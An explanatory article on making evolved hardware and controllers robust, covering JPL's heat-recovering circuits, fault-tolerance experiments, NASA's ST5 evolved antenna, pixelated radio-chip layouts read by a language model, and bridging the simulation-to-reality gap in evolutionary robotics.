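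People did much of the work of making these circuits robust. They found the failures in finished circuits, recognised the unstated assumption behind each failure, and turned it into a test or a restriction for the next search.

The circuit the researchers had manufactured is a six-transistor gate that switches between NAND and NOR when its supply voltage changes between 1.8 and 3.3 volts. They knew of no conventional design that does this. The search used a simplified transistor model, and the researchers then checked the winning circuit with the full model and with a copy of the circuit as its load. The manufactured chip's output agreed very well with the simulation for all the input sequences.

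The search had scored candidates only at the nominal voltages and temperature. Stoica and colleagues then tested the winner with the supply 10% above and below nominal, and at −20 and 200 degrees Celsius, and it passed. It also worked at 1 MHz with a light load, although the search had used 1 kHz with a heavier one. These tests go outside the range of the search, unlike the tests of Thompson's circuits that Gordon and Bentley describe. But Stoica and colleagues do not say whether they ran them on the chip or in the simulator, and they report no measure of how much manufactured copies differ.

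This gate survived 200 degrees, while the first tone detector made errors at 43, because the gate's task was easier to perform robustly. A logic gate only has to settle at a high or low voltage, whereas the tone detector had to measure the length of a pulse using components whose speed changes with temperature. The restrictions on the gate's inputs probably helped too. Robustness still wasn't guaranteed, since most but not all of the circuits that JPL evolved under partial testing passed the voltage and temperature checks.

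### Searching again after heat has broken a circuit

A fixed design works only up to a certain temperature. In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, also at JPL, tried letting a circuit fail and then searching for a replacement on the same hot chip. They used JPL's field-programmable transistor array, which allows a search to connect individual transistors instead of the ready-made logic cells of an FPGA. They evolved each circuit at 27 degrees, blew hot air onto the chip until the output was wrong, and restarted the search at the higher temperature.

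At 280 degrees, the new search recovered a rectifier, a circuit that passes half of each cycle of a wave and holds its output steady for the other half. Its total error was about 6,000, compared with 4,500 for the original at room temperature and 100,000 for an average random candidate. At 245 degrees, the search recovered an amplifier with a gain of 2. People had designed the amplifier's core, and the search found only the feedback around it.

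The third circuit, a filter meant to pass a 1 kHz tone and block a 10 kHz one, recovered only partly. At room temperature, it amplified the 1 kHz tone about 1.4 times, and the 10 kHz tone came out about a fifth as strong as the 1 kHz tone. At 230 degrees, the 1 kHz tone came out at a quarter of its input strength, and the 10 kHz tone was about 60% as strong as that. The new search brought the 1 kHz tone back to slightly above its input strength, but the 10 kHz tone was still about 45% as strong as the 1 kHz tone.

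Keymeulen and colleagues tested each recovered circuit at the temperature at which it had evolved. They do not report what happened when the chip cooled down or became 20 degrees hotter, so the recovered circuits may well work only when hot. The experiments show that the system can find a working circuit under new conditions, but they provide no evidence that any one of its circuits is robust.

The method stopped working above 280 degrees because the switches that connect the transistors behaved like fixed resistors whatever the control voltage, so changing the configuration no longer changed the circuit properly. Re-evolution therefore needs a chip that still responds to programming. This is realistic at milder extremes. In *Re-configurable Electronics Behavior Under Extreme Thermal Environment*, Stoica, Lacayo and colleagues report tests in which JPL's transistor arrays and a commercial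 FPGA operated between −193 and 120 degrees.

The system also needs a working computer to run the search. Keymeulen and colleagues kept theirs at room temperature throughout and acknowledge this as a limitation. They mention the surface of Venus as a possible use, but temperatures there exceed 460 degrees, and the computer would be exposed to that heat too unless engineers protected it. The system must also generate test signals, have the correct response to each, and detect when the circuit has failed.

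The search took only about 20 seconds to run 100 to 200 generations, but the circuit is out of service during that time while the chip tries one faulty candidate after another. That is tolerable for a filter on a scientific instrument but hard to accept for a thruster. Nobody has a chance to inspect the replacement either. Gordon and Bentley cite Stoica's view that sensors could evolve in operation, but that critical spacecraft controls realistically cannot because there is no way to validate the results.

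Most of the extra work of making a design robust comes before anyone uses it, because the search has to test every candidate in more conditions. The resulting design may also perform less well in ordinary conditions than one specialized for them. Once in use, it needs no search computer or test signals, and it never goes out of service to adapt. But engineers must foresee the changes it will face, or hope that its robustness extends a little beyond those they tested. A system that searches again after a change can respond to one that nobody foresaw, provided that the parts that run the search still work.

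NASA Tech Briefs describes a compromise in which engineers evolve several circuits, each for a small part of the total temperature range. In one simulation, an AND gate evolved for 27 degrees gave an increasingly wrong output as the temperature rose to 180, and a new search at 180 degrees produced a good replacement. Keymeulen and colleagues suggest storing circuits for different temperatures in memory before launch and switching between them as the temperature changes. People could then test every circuit in advance, and the spacecraft would not need to run the search. But this covers only foreseen temperatures, and the spacecraft still needs a way to decide when to switch.

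### Fault tolerance and mutation

Heat affects a whole chip, while a fault may affect a single transistor or memory bit. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, Thompson (1995) calls a system fault-tolerant if a defect in its underlying parts leaves it unaffected or makes it worse only gradually. Miller and Hartmann instead use "robustness" for coping with problems that designers expect, and "fault tolerance" mainly for coping with problems they do not. By their definitions, a circuit that a search has scored under a list of faults is robust to those faults rather than fault-tolerant.

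Engineers usually provide fault tolerance by adding spare parts. Thompson argued that an evolutionary search can provide a little of it without them, because most new candidates are mutated copies of good ones. If almost any mutation ruins a design, few of its copies survive, so a slightly worse design whose copies mostly still work can leave more descendants.

Thompson demonstrated this with strings of five bits. The string 00000 has a fitness of 10, 11111 has a fitness of 9, and the five strings one change away from 11111 each score 5. All other strings score zero, including every string one change away from 00000. Thompson ran the search 100 times, each time starting with 30 copies of 00000 and continuing for 200 generations. The population nearly always moved away from 00000 and gathered around 11111, despite its lower fitness.

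The arithmetic shows why. With an average of one mutation per string, each bit flips with probability 0.2, and a copy escapes unchanged with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The expected fitness of a copy of 00000 is then about 10 × 0.33 = 3.3. For 11111 there is a further 0.41 probability of exactly one flip, so the expected fitness is about 9 × 0.33 + 5 × 0.41 = 5.0. (This ignores crossover, the mixing of two parents, which Thompson's search also used.)

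That landscape was contrived to produce the effect. Thompson also tried random 20-bit landscapes, where each bit's contribution depends on ten others. In 250 comparisons, he tested evolved strings against equally fit strings that he found by exhaustive search. On average, the evolved strings lost 5% less fitness from a single mutation, for example 19 points instead of 20. Thompson says it is not known whether such a small effect matters in practice.

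This small benefit helps against a hardware fault only when the fault has the same effect as a mutation. Thompson's example was a circuit that steered a small robot away from walls using a table of 32 bits in a memory chip. The search stored those bits directly in each candidate's string, so a memory bit stuck at the wrong value had the same effect as mutating that bit. A broken motor wire doesn't correspond to any mutation, so this argument doesn't imply any protection against it.

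He flipped each of the 32 bits in turn and measured the controller's performance over sixteen simulated runs of 90 seconds. The controller was quite robust to these faults, although the scoring had not included any of them. He could not produce equally good controllers by any other method for comparison, so the tolerance may have come from the circuit's architecture rather than from the search.

Some searches lack the effect. When a search always keeps its best candidate unchanged, a fragile candidate that scores best survives even if all its mutated copies fail. Even with this rule, the population in the five-bit experiment moved to 11111 when Thompson added more than 10% noise to the scores or made the two peaks equally high. Miller and Hartmann think their search, which keeps only the best circuit, was unlikely to benefit from the effect. The same is probably true of Thompson and Layzell's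 search, which also kept one circuit at a time.

The search has to inject faults during scoring to produce circuits that tolerate other faults, or that tolerate faults better. Testing every candidate under every fault is too slow for all but the smallest systems. Testing each candidate on a random sample of faults favours those that happen to draw harmless ones. Thompson suggests evolving a second population, made up of faults, and scoring each fault by how much damage it does. Daniel Hillis had used this method to find difficult test cases for sorting networks, and it worked better than varying the cases. Thompson warns that the two populations might keep adapting to each other in a repeating cycle.

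He also left one memory fault in place permanently and continued the search. Performance dropped sharply but returned to its old level after 10 generations. This recovery came from re-evolution, like the rectifier's at 280 degrees, so it is weak evidence about whether the original controller could tolerate the fault.

When a fault breaks the best circuit in a population, another member may still work. Gordon and Bentley report that Paul Layzell studied such cases, and that the circuits that still worked contained remnants of an earlier and quite different design. Something similar happened when Thompson moved his population of tone detectors to another region of the chip. To benefit from this, a user has to keep the whole population and be able to test it after the fault.

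### Multipliers built from noisy gates

Miller and Hartmann studied unreliable parts in simulation. Their basic component was a multiplexer, a gate that passes on one of two inputs, *a* or *b*, depending on a third input, *c*. They allowed values between 0 and 1 and added noise:

*y* = *a*(1 − *c*) + *bc* + *mr*,

where *r* is a random number between −1 and 1 and *m* sets the amount of noise. With *m* at zero and inputs of 0 or 1, this is an ordinary digital gate. The task was to multiply two two-bit numbers. There are 16 possible inputs and four output bits for each, so a perfect circuit scores 64. The search tested every candidate with 15 sets of random values and stopped when one was perfect on all 15.

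Circuits evolved without noise took about 2,000 generations on average, and those evolved with *m* at 0.25 took more than 30,000. When the researchers tested the finished circuits with new random values at the same noise level, the scores dropped slightly, but this test did not go beyond the range of noise used in the search.

Circuits that had evolved with more noise held up better when tested at noise levels beyond any used in the search, up to *m* = 1. One reason may be that the noisier searches tended to produce smaller circuits, which have fewer gates to add noise.

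Testing circuits with broken gates went further beyond the conditions of the search, which had never included them. Miller and Hartmann forced gates to output 1 permanently. They chose 1 because 50 of the 64 output bits in a correct multiplication table are zeros, so a circuit that outputs only zeros still scores 50. They found no clear difference between small circuits evolved with noise and those evolved without it. They then rewarded size to get circuits of about 30 gates, and had to accept some that made mistakes even without faults. Among these large circuits, the ones evolved with noise lost fitness much more gradually as faults accumulated.

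Both groups were large, so spare gates alone do not explain the difference. But Miller and Hartmann did not compare either group with a conventional multiplier, so it is unclear whether evolved circuits tolerate faults better than designed ones. Circuits they evolved with faults included in the fitness function tolerated faults even better, but took more computation to evolve.

In a last experiment, Miller and Hartmann drew the random values once and kept them fixed, so that each gate had its own permanent error. The search now found multipliers with six gates, although seven appears to be the minimum for ideal gates of these types. These circuits relied on the errors of individual gates, much as the first tone detector relied on the peculiarities of its chip. Miller and Hartmann tested them only with the errors present during evolution. With different errors, or with ideal gates, a six-gate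 multiplier would probably give wrong answers.

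## The evolved antenna on NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites

Unlike Thompson's tone detector, which stayed in the laboratory, an evolved antenna has flown in space. NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission on 22 March 2006 to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Each satellite weighed about 25 kilograms and carried two antennas, one on top and one underneath. An evolutionary search produced the shape of one of them, a bent wire. Linden, Hornby and colleagues described the project in 2006 and called this antenna the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

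The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz, weigh under 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15 centimetres high and wide. The main requirements concerned gain and reflected power. Gain is the strength of an antenna's signal in a given direction, measured here in dBic, or decibels relative to an ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarised waves equally in all directions. The antenna needed a gain of at least 0 dBic, equal to the ideal antenna's, everywhere between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis. The voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) measures how much power an antenna reflects back towards the transmitter, with 1 meaning none. The limits were 1.2 when transmitting and 1.5 when receiving, which allow reflections of about 0.8% and 4% of the power.

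NASA had originally hired a contractor, who used conventional methods to design a quadrifilar helix, an antenna of four wires wound in a spiral. The evolved antenna can therefore be compared with a human design made for the same job, unlike the tone detector.

### Building a wire from commands

*Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) describes two ways the team encoded an antenna. One search evolved a list of numbers, and the other evolved a small program of construction commands. In the program, a "forward" command adds a straight piece of wire, and "rotate" commands change the direction of the wire that follows. Every antenna starts with 0.4 cm of wire pointing straight up. A program that goes forward 1 cm, rotates 90 degrees about a horizontal axis and goes forward 2 cm would make a wire that rises 1.4 cm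 and then runs level for 2 cm. If a mutation changes the rotation to 45 degrees, all the wire beyond the bend changes direction. The commands form a tree, so the wire can fork.

People narrowed the search before it began. They chose a wire antenna because they had experience with that type, and they required four identical arms at right angles to one another. The search evolved one arm, and the software added three rotated copies.

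An electromagnetic simulator then calculated each candidate's gain every 5 degrees and its VSWR at both frequencies. The fitness, which the search tried to make as small as possible, was

*F* = VSWR score × gain error × gain outliers,

where the last factor counts the directions in which gain fell below the acceptable minimum. The VSWR score pushed hard until a design met the limits, more gently after that, and not at all below 1.1. A product lets a good factor make up for a bad one, whereas the mission's requirements all had to hold at once. A low *F* was therefore a guide to good designs, and someone still had to check the winner against each requirement.

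Hornby and colleagues also altered candidate antennas at random to imitate manufacturing errors, and kept the worst of the resulting scores. This applies the worst-case objective to errors in the design itself, but covers only the errors that were sampled. Such errors matter because the transmitted wavelength is only 3.5 cm, so a bend that is a millimetre out of place is off by about 3% of a wavelength. Even with this precaution, the team had difficulty making forked antennas precisely enough, and later banned forks.

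The first search took about ten hours of computing, according to a NASA statement carried by SpaceNews. The team built the best antenna from each encoding. Hornby and colleagues say both outperformed the contractor's antenna, though the team had earlier called the three comparable. One of the evolved designs, ST5-3-10, met the mission's requirements and was on course to fly.

### A lower orbit and a second search

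NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit while the first evolved antenna was in flight-qualification testing. The original orbit was a long ellipse reaching about 35,000 km above the Earth, and the new one was much lower. The antenna therefore also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40 degrees of its axis, about a third of the strength of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

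ST5-3-10 could not provide a signal along its axis. Directly above the antenna, the signals from the horizontal currents in opposite arms cancel, and vertical currents do not radiate straight up. Any antenna with four identical arms driven together therefore has a null, a direction with no signal, along its axis. The original score did not include angles within 40 degrees of the axis, but including them would not have removed the null, because the engineers had required the four-arm symmetry, which excluded every design without a null.

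The second search allowed a single arm without forks and replaced the count of outliers with a measure of how evenly the gain was spread around the axis. The satellites spun about 40 times a minute, so an uneven pattern would have made the signal rise and fall with every turn.

The new gain error used a target and a floor for each angle. It added one point for each decibel between the target and the floor that the antenna fell short, and three for each decibel below the floor. At 60 degrees from the axis the target was 2 dBic and the floor 0, so a gain of 1 dBic added one point, while −1 dBic added 2 + 3 = 5. In the receiving band, a gain of −1 dBic at 20 degrees added half a point, because the angles near the axis had a tenth of the weight. The target at 60 degrees was 2 dB above the mission's requirement, so an antenna that reached it could lose over a third of its strength in that direction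 between simulation and flight and still comply.

The team took less than a month to change the software and evolve the antenna that flew, ST5-33-142-7. If the second search took roughly as long as the first, computing accounted for only a small part of that time. The team presumably spent the rest working out why the old design was unsuitable, rewriting the score and building a prototype.

The first antenna was not robust to the change of orbit. It radiated exactly as before, but the ground stations would now be in directions where it was weak. The episode is sometimes taken as a success for evolved design, and it was a success for the design process, which allowed a quick redesign. JPL's overheated circuits also needed a new search, but that search ran on the damaged chip without anyone redefining the task. For the antenna, people had to diagnose the problem and lift a restriction they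 had set themselves. Redesign was enough because the satellites were still on the ground, whereas after launch the antenna could not have been replaced.

When engineers know in advance that a design must meet several sets of requirements, they can include them all in one search. The same team did this for TDRS-C, a planned NASA communications satellite that needed two types of antenna element, one that only received and one that also transmitted. Their search found a single element that met both specifications, and Linden and colleagues say that its laboratory measurements agreed well with the simulation.

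### Chamber, mock-up and flight

ST5-33-142-7 was first tested in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The tests confirmed that it met the mission's requirements. They were in effect a held-out test of both the simulator and the antenna.

An antenna behaves differently when there is metal around it, and each satellite had two antennas. The team therefore also measured pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the spacecraft:

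| Pair of antennas on the mock-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional helices | 38% |
| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

Linden and colleagues attribute the power savings to the evolved antenna's high gain over a wider range of angles. They also report that its pattern had only small ripples between 40 and 80 degrees, where coverage mattered most. The evolved antenna needed no phasing circuit, the extra part that feeds a helix's wires in the right sequence. It took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the helix.

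The table slightly overstates the evolved design's performance on the mission. Each satellite flew with one antenna of each kind, so the relevant figure is 80%. The patterns the team measured on the mock-up and published are for an evolved antenna labelled ST5-104.33, which is neither the first design nor the one that flew. The contractor joined when the mission was first planned, so the helix may have been designed for the old orbit, which would have put it at a disadvantage. The gap between 38% and 80% is still large, and the cautious conclusion is that the evolved antenna was clearly good enough and probably better than the helix.

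The satellites operated for their planned period, but this is weaker evidence about the antenna than the chamber measurements are. A working radio link shows that the gain was sufficient, but not by how much, and the helix on the other side of each satellite handled some of the communication.

### Why nobody had to explain the shape

Linden and colleagues describe the antenna as unusual and organic-looking, and doubt that an expert would have produced anything like it. NASA still adopted it, based on measurements from the chamber tests and then from flight qualification, which for spacecraft hardware generally includes shaking it as a launch would and heating and cooling it in a vacuum. Tech Briefs describes the same sequence, in which the new design gained approval before engineers built flight-qualified copies and installed them on the satellites.

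Elektor's objection to Thompson's circuit, that nobody can verify what nobody fully understands, is much weaker for this antenna. A wire antenna's response to a signal does not depend on earlier signals, so it cannot have the kind of fault that JPL found in its NAND gate, which failed only when the inputs changed slowly. The antenna had to work in two narrow frequency bands and a limited range of directions, and engineers can measure its gain across all of them in a test chamber. The remaining questions were mostly mechanical, such as whether a bend would shift during launch, and engineers can test that on a shaking table without understanding why the shape works.

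The antenna was also less mysterious than the tone detector, which had never worked in simulation. No expert could easily say why a particular bend was there, but the simulator predicted the behaviour of the whole wire well enough that the built antenna met its requirements. Linden and colleagues are optimistic about evolutionary design only in fields with simulators that are fast, accurate and capable enough.

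### Radio chips made of metal tiles

More recent work applies the same approach inside radio chips. Much of such a chip consists of passive metal structures that filter signals or pass power between parts of the circuit without reflecting it. Engineers traditionally build these from textbook shapes. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, among others, instead divides the area into a grid of small tiles and uses a program to choose which ones to fill with metal. The finished layouts look like QR codes. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm, a common form of evolutionary search, to place the tiles.

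Full electromagnetic simulation of thousands of candidates is slow, so researchers often train a neural network to imitate the simulator and use its predictions in the search. The search can then exploit the network's errors as well as the simulator's. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors in the network can lead to layouts that fail in the full simulation. It shows a layout in which one extra metal tile substantially changes how much signal gets through. A network trained on other layouts may fail to predict such a jump, and a person looking at the pattern would probably miss it too.

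Some of these designs have been built. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) combines a genetic algorithm with a neural network and plots measurements of two finished amplifiers against simulations between 2.6 and 2.8 GHz. Later chips may be harder to inspect. According to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), Princeton's early work used one layer of metal, while a newer method from the University of Southern California uses several.

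Zhou and Sengupta say that tiled structures are known to work but that few people have studied how. When a search fails, or performance shifts after manufacture, engineers have no established method for finding the cause. The ST5 team could see from their antenna's four symmetrical arms why the signal vanished overhead, but engineers can't find a cause that way in a grid of 324 tiles, some of them connected to nothing.

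Zhou and Sengupta therefore tested whether a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, could read the layouts. The model received each grid as text, along with simulated values for a few simple shapes, and had no calculator or simulator. It correctly traced which metal was connected to which in all 22 layouts, but its predictions of performance were less accurate. For the eight evolved layouts, its predicted reflection coefficients, which describe the reflected wave, differed from the simulated ones by 0.30 on average, where the largest possible difference is 2. A fixed guess of 50 ohms gave an average error of 0.76. When asked what frequency each layout was designed for, the model came within 15% for all three 80 GHz designs but answered 55 to 90 GHz for the five 40 GHz designs.

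The average error was only 0.15 on five random patterns of tiles, so optimising a layout for a purpose did not make it easier to read. With so few layouts, the difference may not mean much. Most of the error came from the model's account of how the circuit worked rather than from its arithmetic. When Zhou and Sengupta withheld the values for simple shapes, the error on the evolved layouts rose to 0.47.

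Few studies of evolved designs test judgements made by inspection against the design's actual behaviour in this way. The reader was a language model, so the result is weak evidence of how well an engineer would do. But it shows that a reader can identify every connection correctly and still misjudge the frequency at which the structure works.

Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven evolved designs that had missed their specifications. It could change up to twelve tiles in each and see the results of five simulations. All seven improved, and five met their specifications. Zhou and Sengupta used the same simulator to guide and evaluate the repairs, so a repaired layout would still need physical measurements like those made of the ST5 antenna at Goddard.

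## Robot controllers evolved in simulation and run on real robots

The simulator that scored the ST5 antenna was accurate enough that the built antenna met its requirements. Robots are harder to simulate. Wheels slip, sensors give unsteady readings, and errors accumulate because each movement changes what the robot senses next. If a simulated robot turns exactly 90 degrees where the real one turns 87, the two face 30 degrees apart after ten turns. Such differences cause the reality gap, the performance lost when a controller moves from a simulator to a physical robot. (A controller is the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands.)

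Researchers use simulators because real robots are slow to test. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment that took 65 hours to evolve collision-free driving on a small robot, with 100 generations of 39 minutes each. The robot also needs a continuous power supply and a way to return to its starting position, and machines break down under constant battering.

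### How selection widens the gap

Suppose a simulator leaves out wheel slip. Controller A drives cautiously and scores 70 both in the simulator and on a real floor. Controller B takes corners at full speed and scores 85 in the simulator but only 60 on the floor, where it slides into walls. The search keeps B. Some of B's mutated copies corner even faster and score even higher in the simulator, so with each generation the surviving controllers depend more on the absence of slip.

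A lucky score from a noisy instrument tends to fall on a second measurement, but this simulator gives controller B a score of 85 every time, so repeating the test in the same simulator can't reveal the problem. B's descendants also inherit the advantage.

### Too little noise and too much

One remedy is to add noise to the simulator, so that no controller can depend on an exact turn. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how much noise to add. Their robot, the Khepera, is a cylinder 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and motors responded, fitted equations to the measurements, and ran the resulting simulator with no noise, with the amount they had observed on the real robot, and with double that amount.

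They evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp, with five runs of each task at each setting. For obstacle avoidance, the fitness was

*F* = *V*(1 − √*D*),

where *V* is the sum of the wheel speeds over a trial and *D* is the absolute value of the summed differences between the left and right wheels, both normalised. Left and right turns cancel in *D*, so the formula rewards a robot that drives fast and doesn't always turn the same way.

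The researchers then loaded the 30 finished controllers onto the real robot. They gave each one a mark out of ten for the quality of its behaviour in simulation, and another for how closely its real behaviour matched the simulated one. The averages were:

| Noise in simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
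| As observed | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The observed noise level got the best marks in every column. But five runs per setting is a small sample, the marks were subjective, and Jakobi and colleagues do not mention hiding the noise setting from the people who gave them. The better evidence comes from two individual failures whose causes the researchers could identify.

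The first controller evolved without noise. In the simulator, it always turned exactly 90 degrees and circled the room indefinitely without hitting anything. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it could not settle into the same circuit. The controller's network also could not detect objects on one side, and the robot eventually hit objects.

The second controller evolved with double noise and drove towards the lamp using two sensors, each controlling the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, the light on the sensors was too weak for both to register at once. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings up together and drove the robot forwards. The real robot had too little noise for this to work, so it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The researchers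 gave this controller 7 for quality in simulation but 2 for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

Across all 30 controllers, the correlation between the published marks for quality in simulation and for how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation is about −0.06, so controllers that looked better in simulation were apparently no more likely to behave the same way on the robot. This is only indirect evidence about whether people could have picked out the controllers that would transfer, since nobody was asked to predict anything and a mediocre controller can transfer perfectly. One lamp-seeker, for example, got 5 for quality and 10 for the match.

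Noise also affected which strategies evolved. Without it, the search tended to find strategies that scored very well or very badly depending on where the robot started, and two trials per candidate were too few to eliminate them. With double noise, the same controller could get very different scores in two otherwise identical tests. Jakobi and colleagues think it was probably a coincidence that the same level of noise was best for both quality and transfer to the real robot.

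Simulated sensor noise may need the right structure as well as the right amount. In *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, Meeden (1998) found that some groups of sensors err together, whereas the standard model gave each sensor independent noise. A controller can reduce independent noise by averaging several sensors, but averaging does little when all of them read too high at once. In Meeden's experiments, a noise model that combined shared and independent errors improved transfer to the real robot.

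### Simulators that vary what the controller must not use

Jakobi concluded from the double-noise failures that controllers could rely on the extra noise because it was present in every trial. He therefore proposed changing the simulator itself between trials.

In this method, the designer first chooses the few interactions between robot and surroundings that the task needs, which Jakobi calls the base set. The simulator models these, roughly if necessary. To be complete, it must also contain other features, which may have no counterpart in reality. The program varies these other features so much from trial to trial that a controller relying on them cannot score well consistently. It also varies the base set slightly, so that successful controllers have to tolerate errors in the model.

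Jakobi also used a different standard of success, under which a controller crosses the reality gap if it reliably does its task on the real robot, even if it behaves differently there than in simulation.

In his first experiment, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor past a lamp on one side, then had to turn towards the lamp's side at the T-junction at the end. The simulator, about 300 lines of code, contained no junction. Once the simulated robot had gone far enough, the program moved it to the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. A real robot at this point would have the opening of the first corridor behind it, but the simulated one had a continuous wall there. The program therefore set the sensor readings for that part of the wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so a controller that used them could not do well every time.

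The program also varied the corridor's width between 13 and 23 cm, the length of the first corridor between 40 and 60 cm, and the starting direction by up to 22.5 degrees either way. It added a random error to the wheel speeds that stayed the same throughout each trial, so the robot drifted when it should have gone straight.

The search took about four hours and simulated more than 17 months of driving. Jakobi then tested one evolved network on a real Khepera, with 20 trials in each of three corridors, and it succeeded in all 60. The narrowest corridor was 11 cm wide, below the simulator's range of 13 to 23 cm, so the result is also modest evidence of robustness beyond the design conditions.

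In the second, harder experiment, a camera robot hanging from an overhead frame had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. Researchers at Sussex had already evolved controllers for this task on the robot itself, which avoided the reality gap because there were no simulator errors to exploit. After about 36 hours, the controllers were roughly 80% reliable, but they had overfitted to the laboratory's lighting. They failed if someone opened the blinds by day or if the overhead lighting was wrong, and they failed completely when the researchers switched on a set of lamps flashing at different rates.

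Jakobi's simulator relied on only two assumptions about what the camera would see. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, the walls would be between 0 and 13 and the shapes between 14 and 15. The floor and ceiling could have any value. Within these ranges, the brightness changed over time in some trials, changed with the robot's direction in others, and stayed constant in the rest. To allow for a warped mirror in front of the real camera, the simulator also shifted each corner of the triangle and square by up to 5 cm.

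After nearly 6,000 generations, which took about 12 hours of computing, Jakobi tested an evolved network on the real robot under the flashing lamps. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. The robot ran out of time in three of the failures, and in another Jakobi was blocking the lamps while working on the rails. He could not explain the fifth failure.

This is good evidence that the approach can work, though Jakobi reports hardware trials for only one network on each task. His controllers are also hard to compare directly with the earlier ones because they use a different type of network. He first tried the earlier experiment's type in his simulator, but switched after repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller.

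The method's main drawback, as those failed runs show, is that nothing may evolve if the simulator varies too much. The method also depends on a person identifying every feature of the simulator that has no basis in reality, which Jakobi considers the hardest part. The JPL engineers had the same difficulty with their logic gates, and discovered some of their assumptions only after a finished gate had failed. A minimal simulator also prevents the search from finding useful effects that nobody thought to model, such as the one that let Thompson's search time pulses without a clock.

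### Predicting which behaviours will transfer

Both methods require researchers to decide in advance what the simulator might get wrong. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux instead used a few trials on the real robot to find out where the simulator could be trusted. They call this the transferability approach, and *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) is a short introduction to it.

The search runs in simulation, but researchers test a few of its controllers on the robot and measure how much the real and simulated results differ. A program uses these measurements to build a function that predicts, from a description of a behaviour, how well the simulator will match reality. The search then selects for both fitness and predicted transferability. In the wheel-slip example, one real trial of controller B would show that its simulated score was 25 points too high. The function would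 then predict poor transfer for other controllers that corner fast, and A could be selected despite its lower simulated score.

This saves real trials because each one gives information about similar behaviours. But the accuracy of the predictions depends on how the program describes a behaviour. If the description leaves out cornering speed, A and B may look alike, and the prediction will be wrong for one of them. The method can also reject a controller that works well on the robot because of effects the simulator omits. Thompson's tone detector, which worked on its chip but never in simulation, would have had very low transferability.

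*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2014) applied the approach to a six-legged robot. The search built a repertoire of controllers that take the robot to different places, rather than looking for one best way to walk. It rewarded new behaviours and compared each controller's quality only with that of controllers that behaved similarly. Methods of this kind are now called quality-diversity searches. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013), an earlier version of the article, reports that the transferability approach further reduced the time needed to build the repertoire.

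With only a few dozen short experiments on the robot, the search produced a large repertoire of controllers that let the robot reach every point within its range. But the final tests used the same robot that had guided the search, so they show that the controllers transfer to that robot, but they don't show how well the controllers would work on a different floor or with a damaged leg.

Members of the same research group had treated performance in new environments as a separate problem from simulator accuracy. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues point out that researchers usually score controllers in one or a few environments, which does not guarantee good performance in a new one. A controller evolved in a perfectly accurate simulation of one room could still fail in another.

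### How many conditions are enough

The usual way to prepare a controller for varied conditions is to vary the conditions during the search. Pagliuca and Nolfi measured how much variation was worthwhile, using a simulated cart that had to keep two hinged poles upright. Each trial began with the cart and poles at different positions and speeds. A controller's performance was the fraction of time it kept the cart and poles within limits, averaged over 500 new starting states.

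Every search had the same budget of 32 million trials. More starting states per candidate therefore meant fewer candidates. The table gives average performance over 40 runs for three of the five search methods they compared:

| Starting states per candidate | xNES | CMA-ES | Simple strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.508 | 0.413 | 0.213 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.477 | 0.123 |
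| 200 | 0.600 | 0.504 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.517 | 0.412 | 0.088 |

One starting state was far too few for any method, and 1,000 was wasteful because the budget then covers at most 32,000 candidates, compared with 640,000 when each is tested from 50 states. Pagliuca and Nolfi conclude that about 50 states are enough for any method, but that seems too general, since the simple strategy did best with 10.

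How often the starting states changed also affected performance. With the same 20 states throughout the search, CMA-ES reached 0.364. With a new set every 25 generations, it reached 0.571, because lines of controllers suited only to the old states tended to die out when the states changed. Changing the states in every generation reduced performance to 0.455, which Pagliuca and Nolfi attribute to noisier selection. The other main method, xNES, did not have this problem and reached 0.567 with new states in every generation.

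These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 500 states to choose each run's best controller and to report its performance. This bias is unlikely to explain differences as large as those in the table.

The number of conditions needed also depends on the task. In a car-racing simulator, testing each candidate from three starting positions was enough to evolve controllers that drove further in the time allowed than the best human-written driver on the same track. Only the starting position varied, so the result gives little indication of how the controllers would do on another track, and even less of how they would do in a real car.

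### Controllers for more than one body

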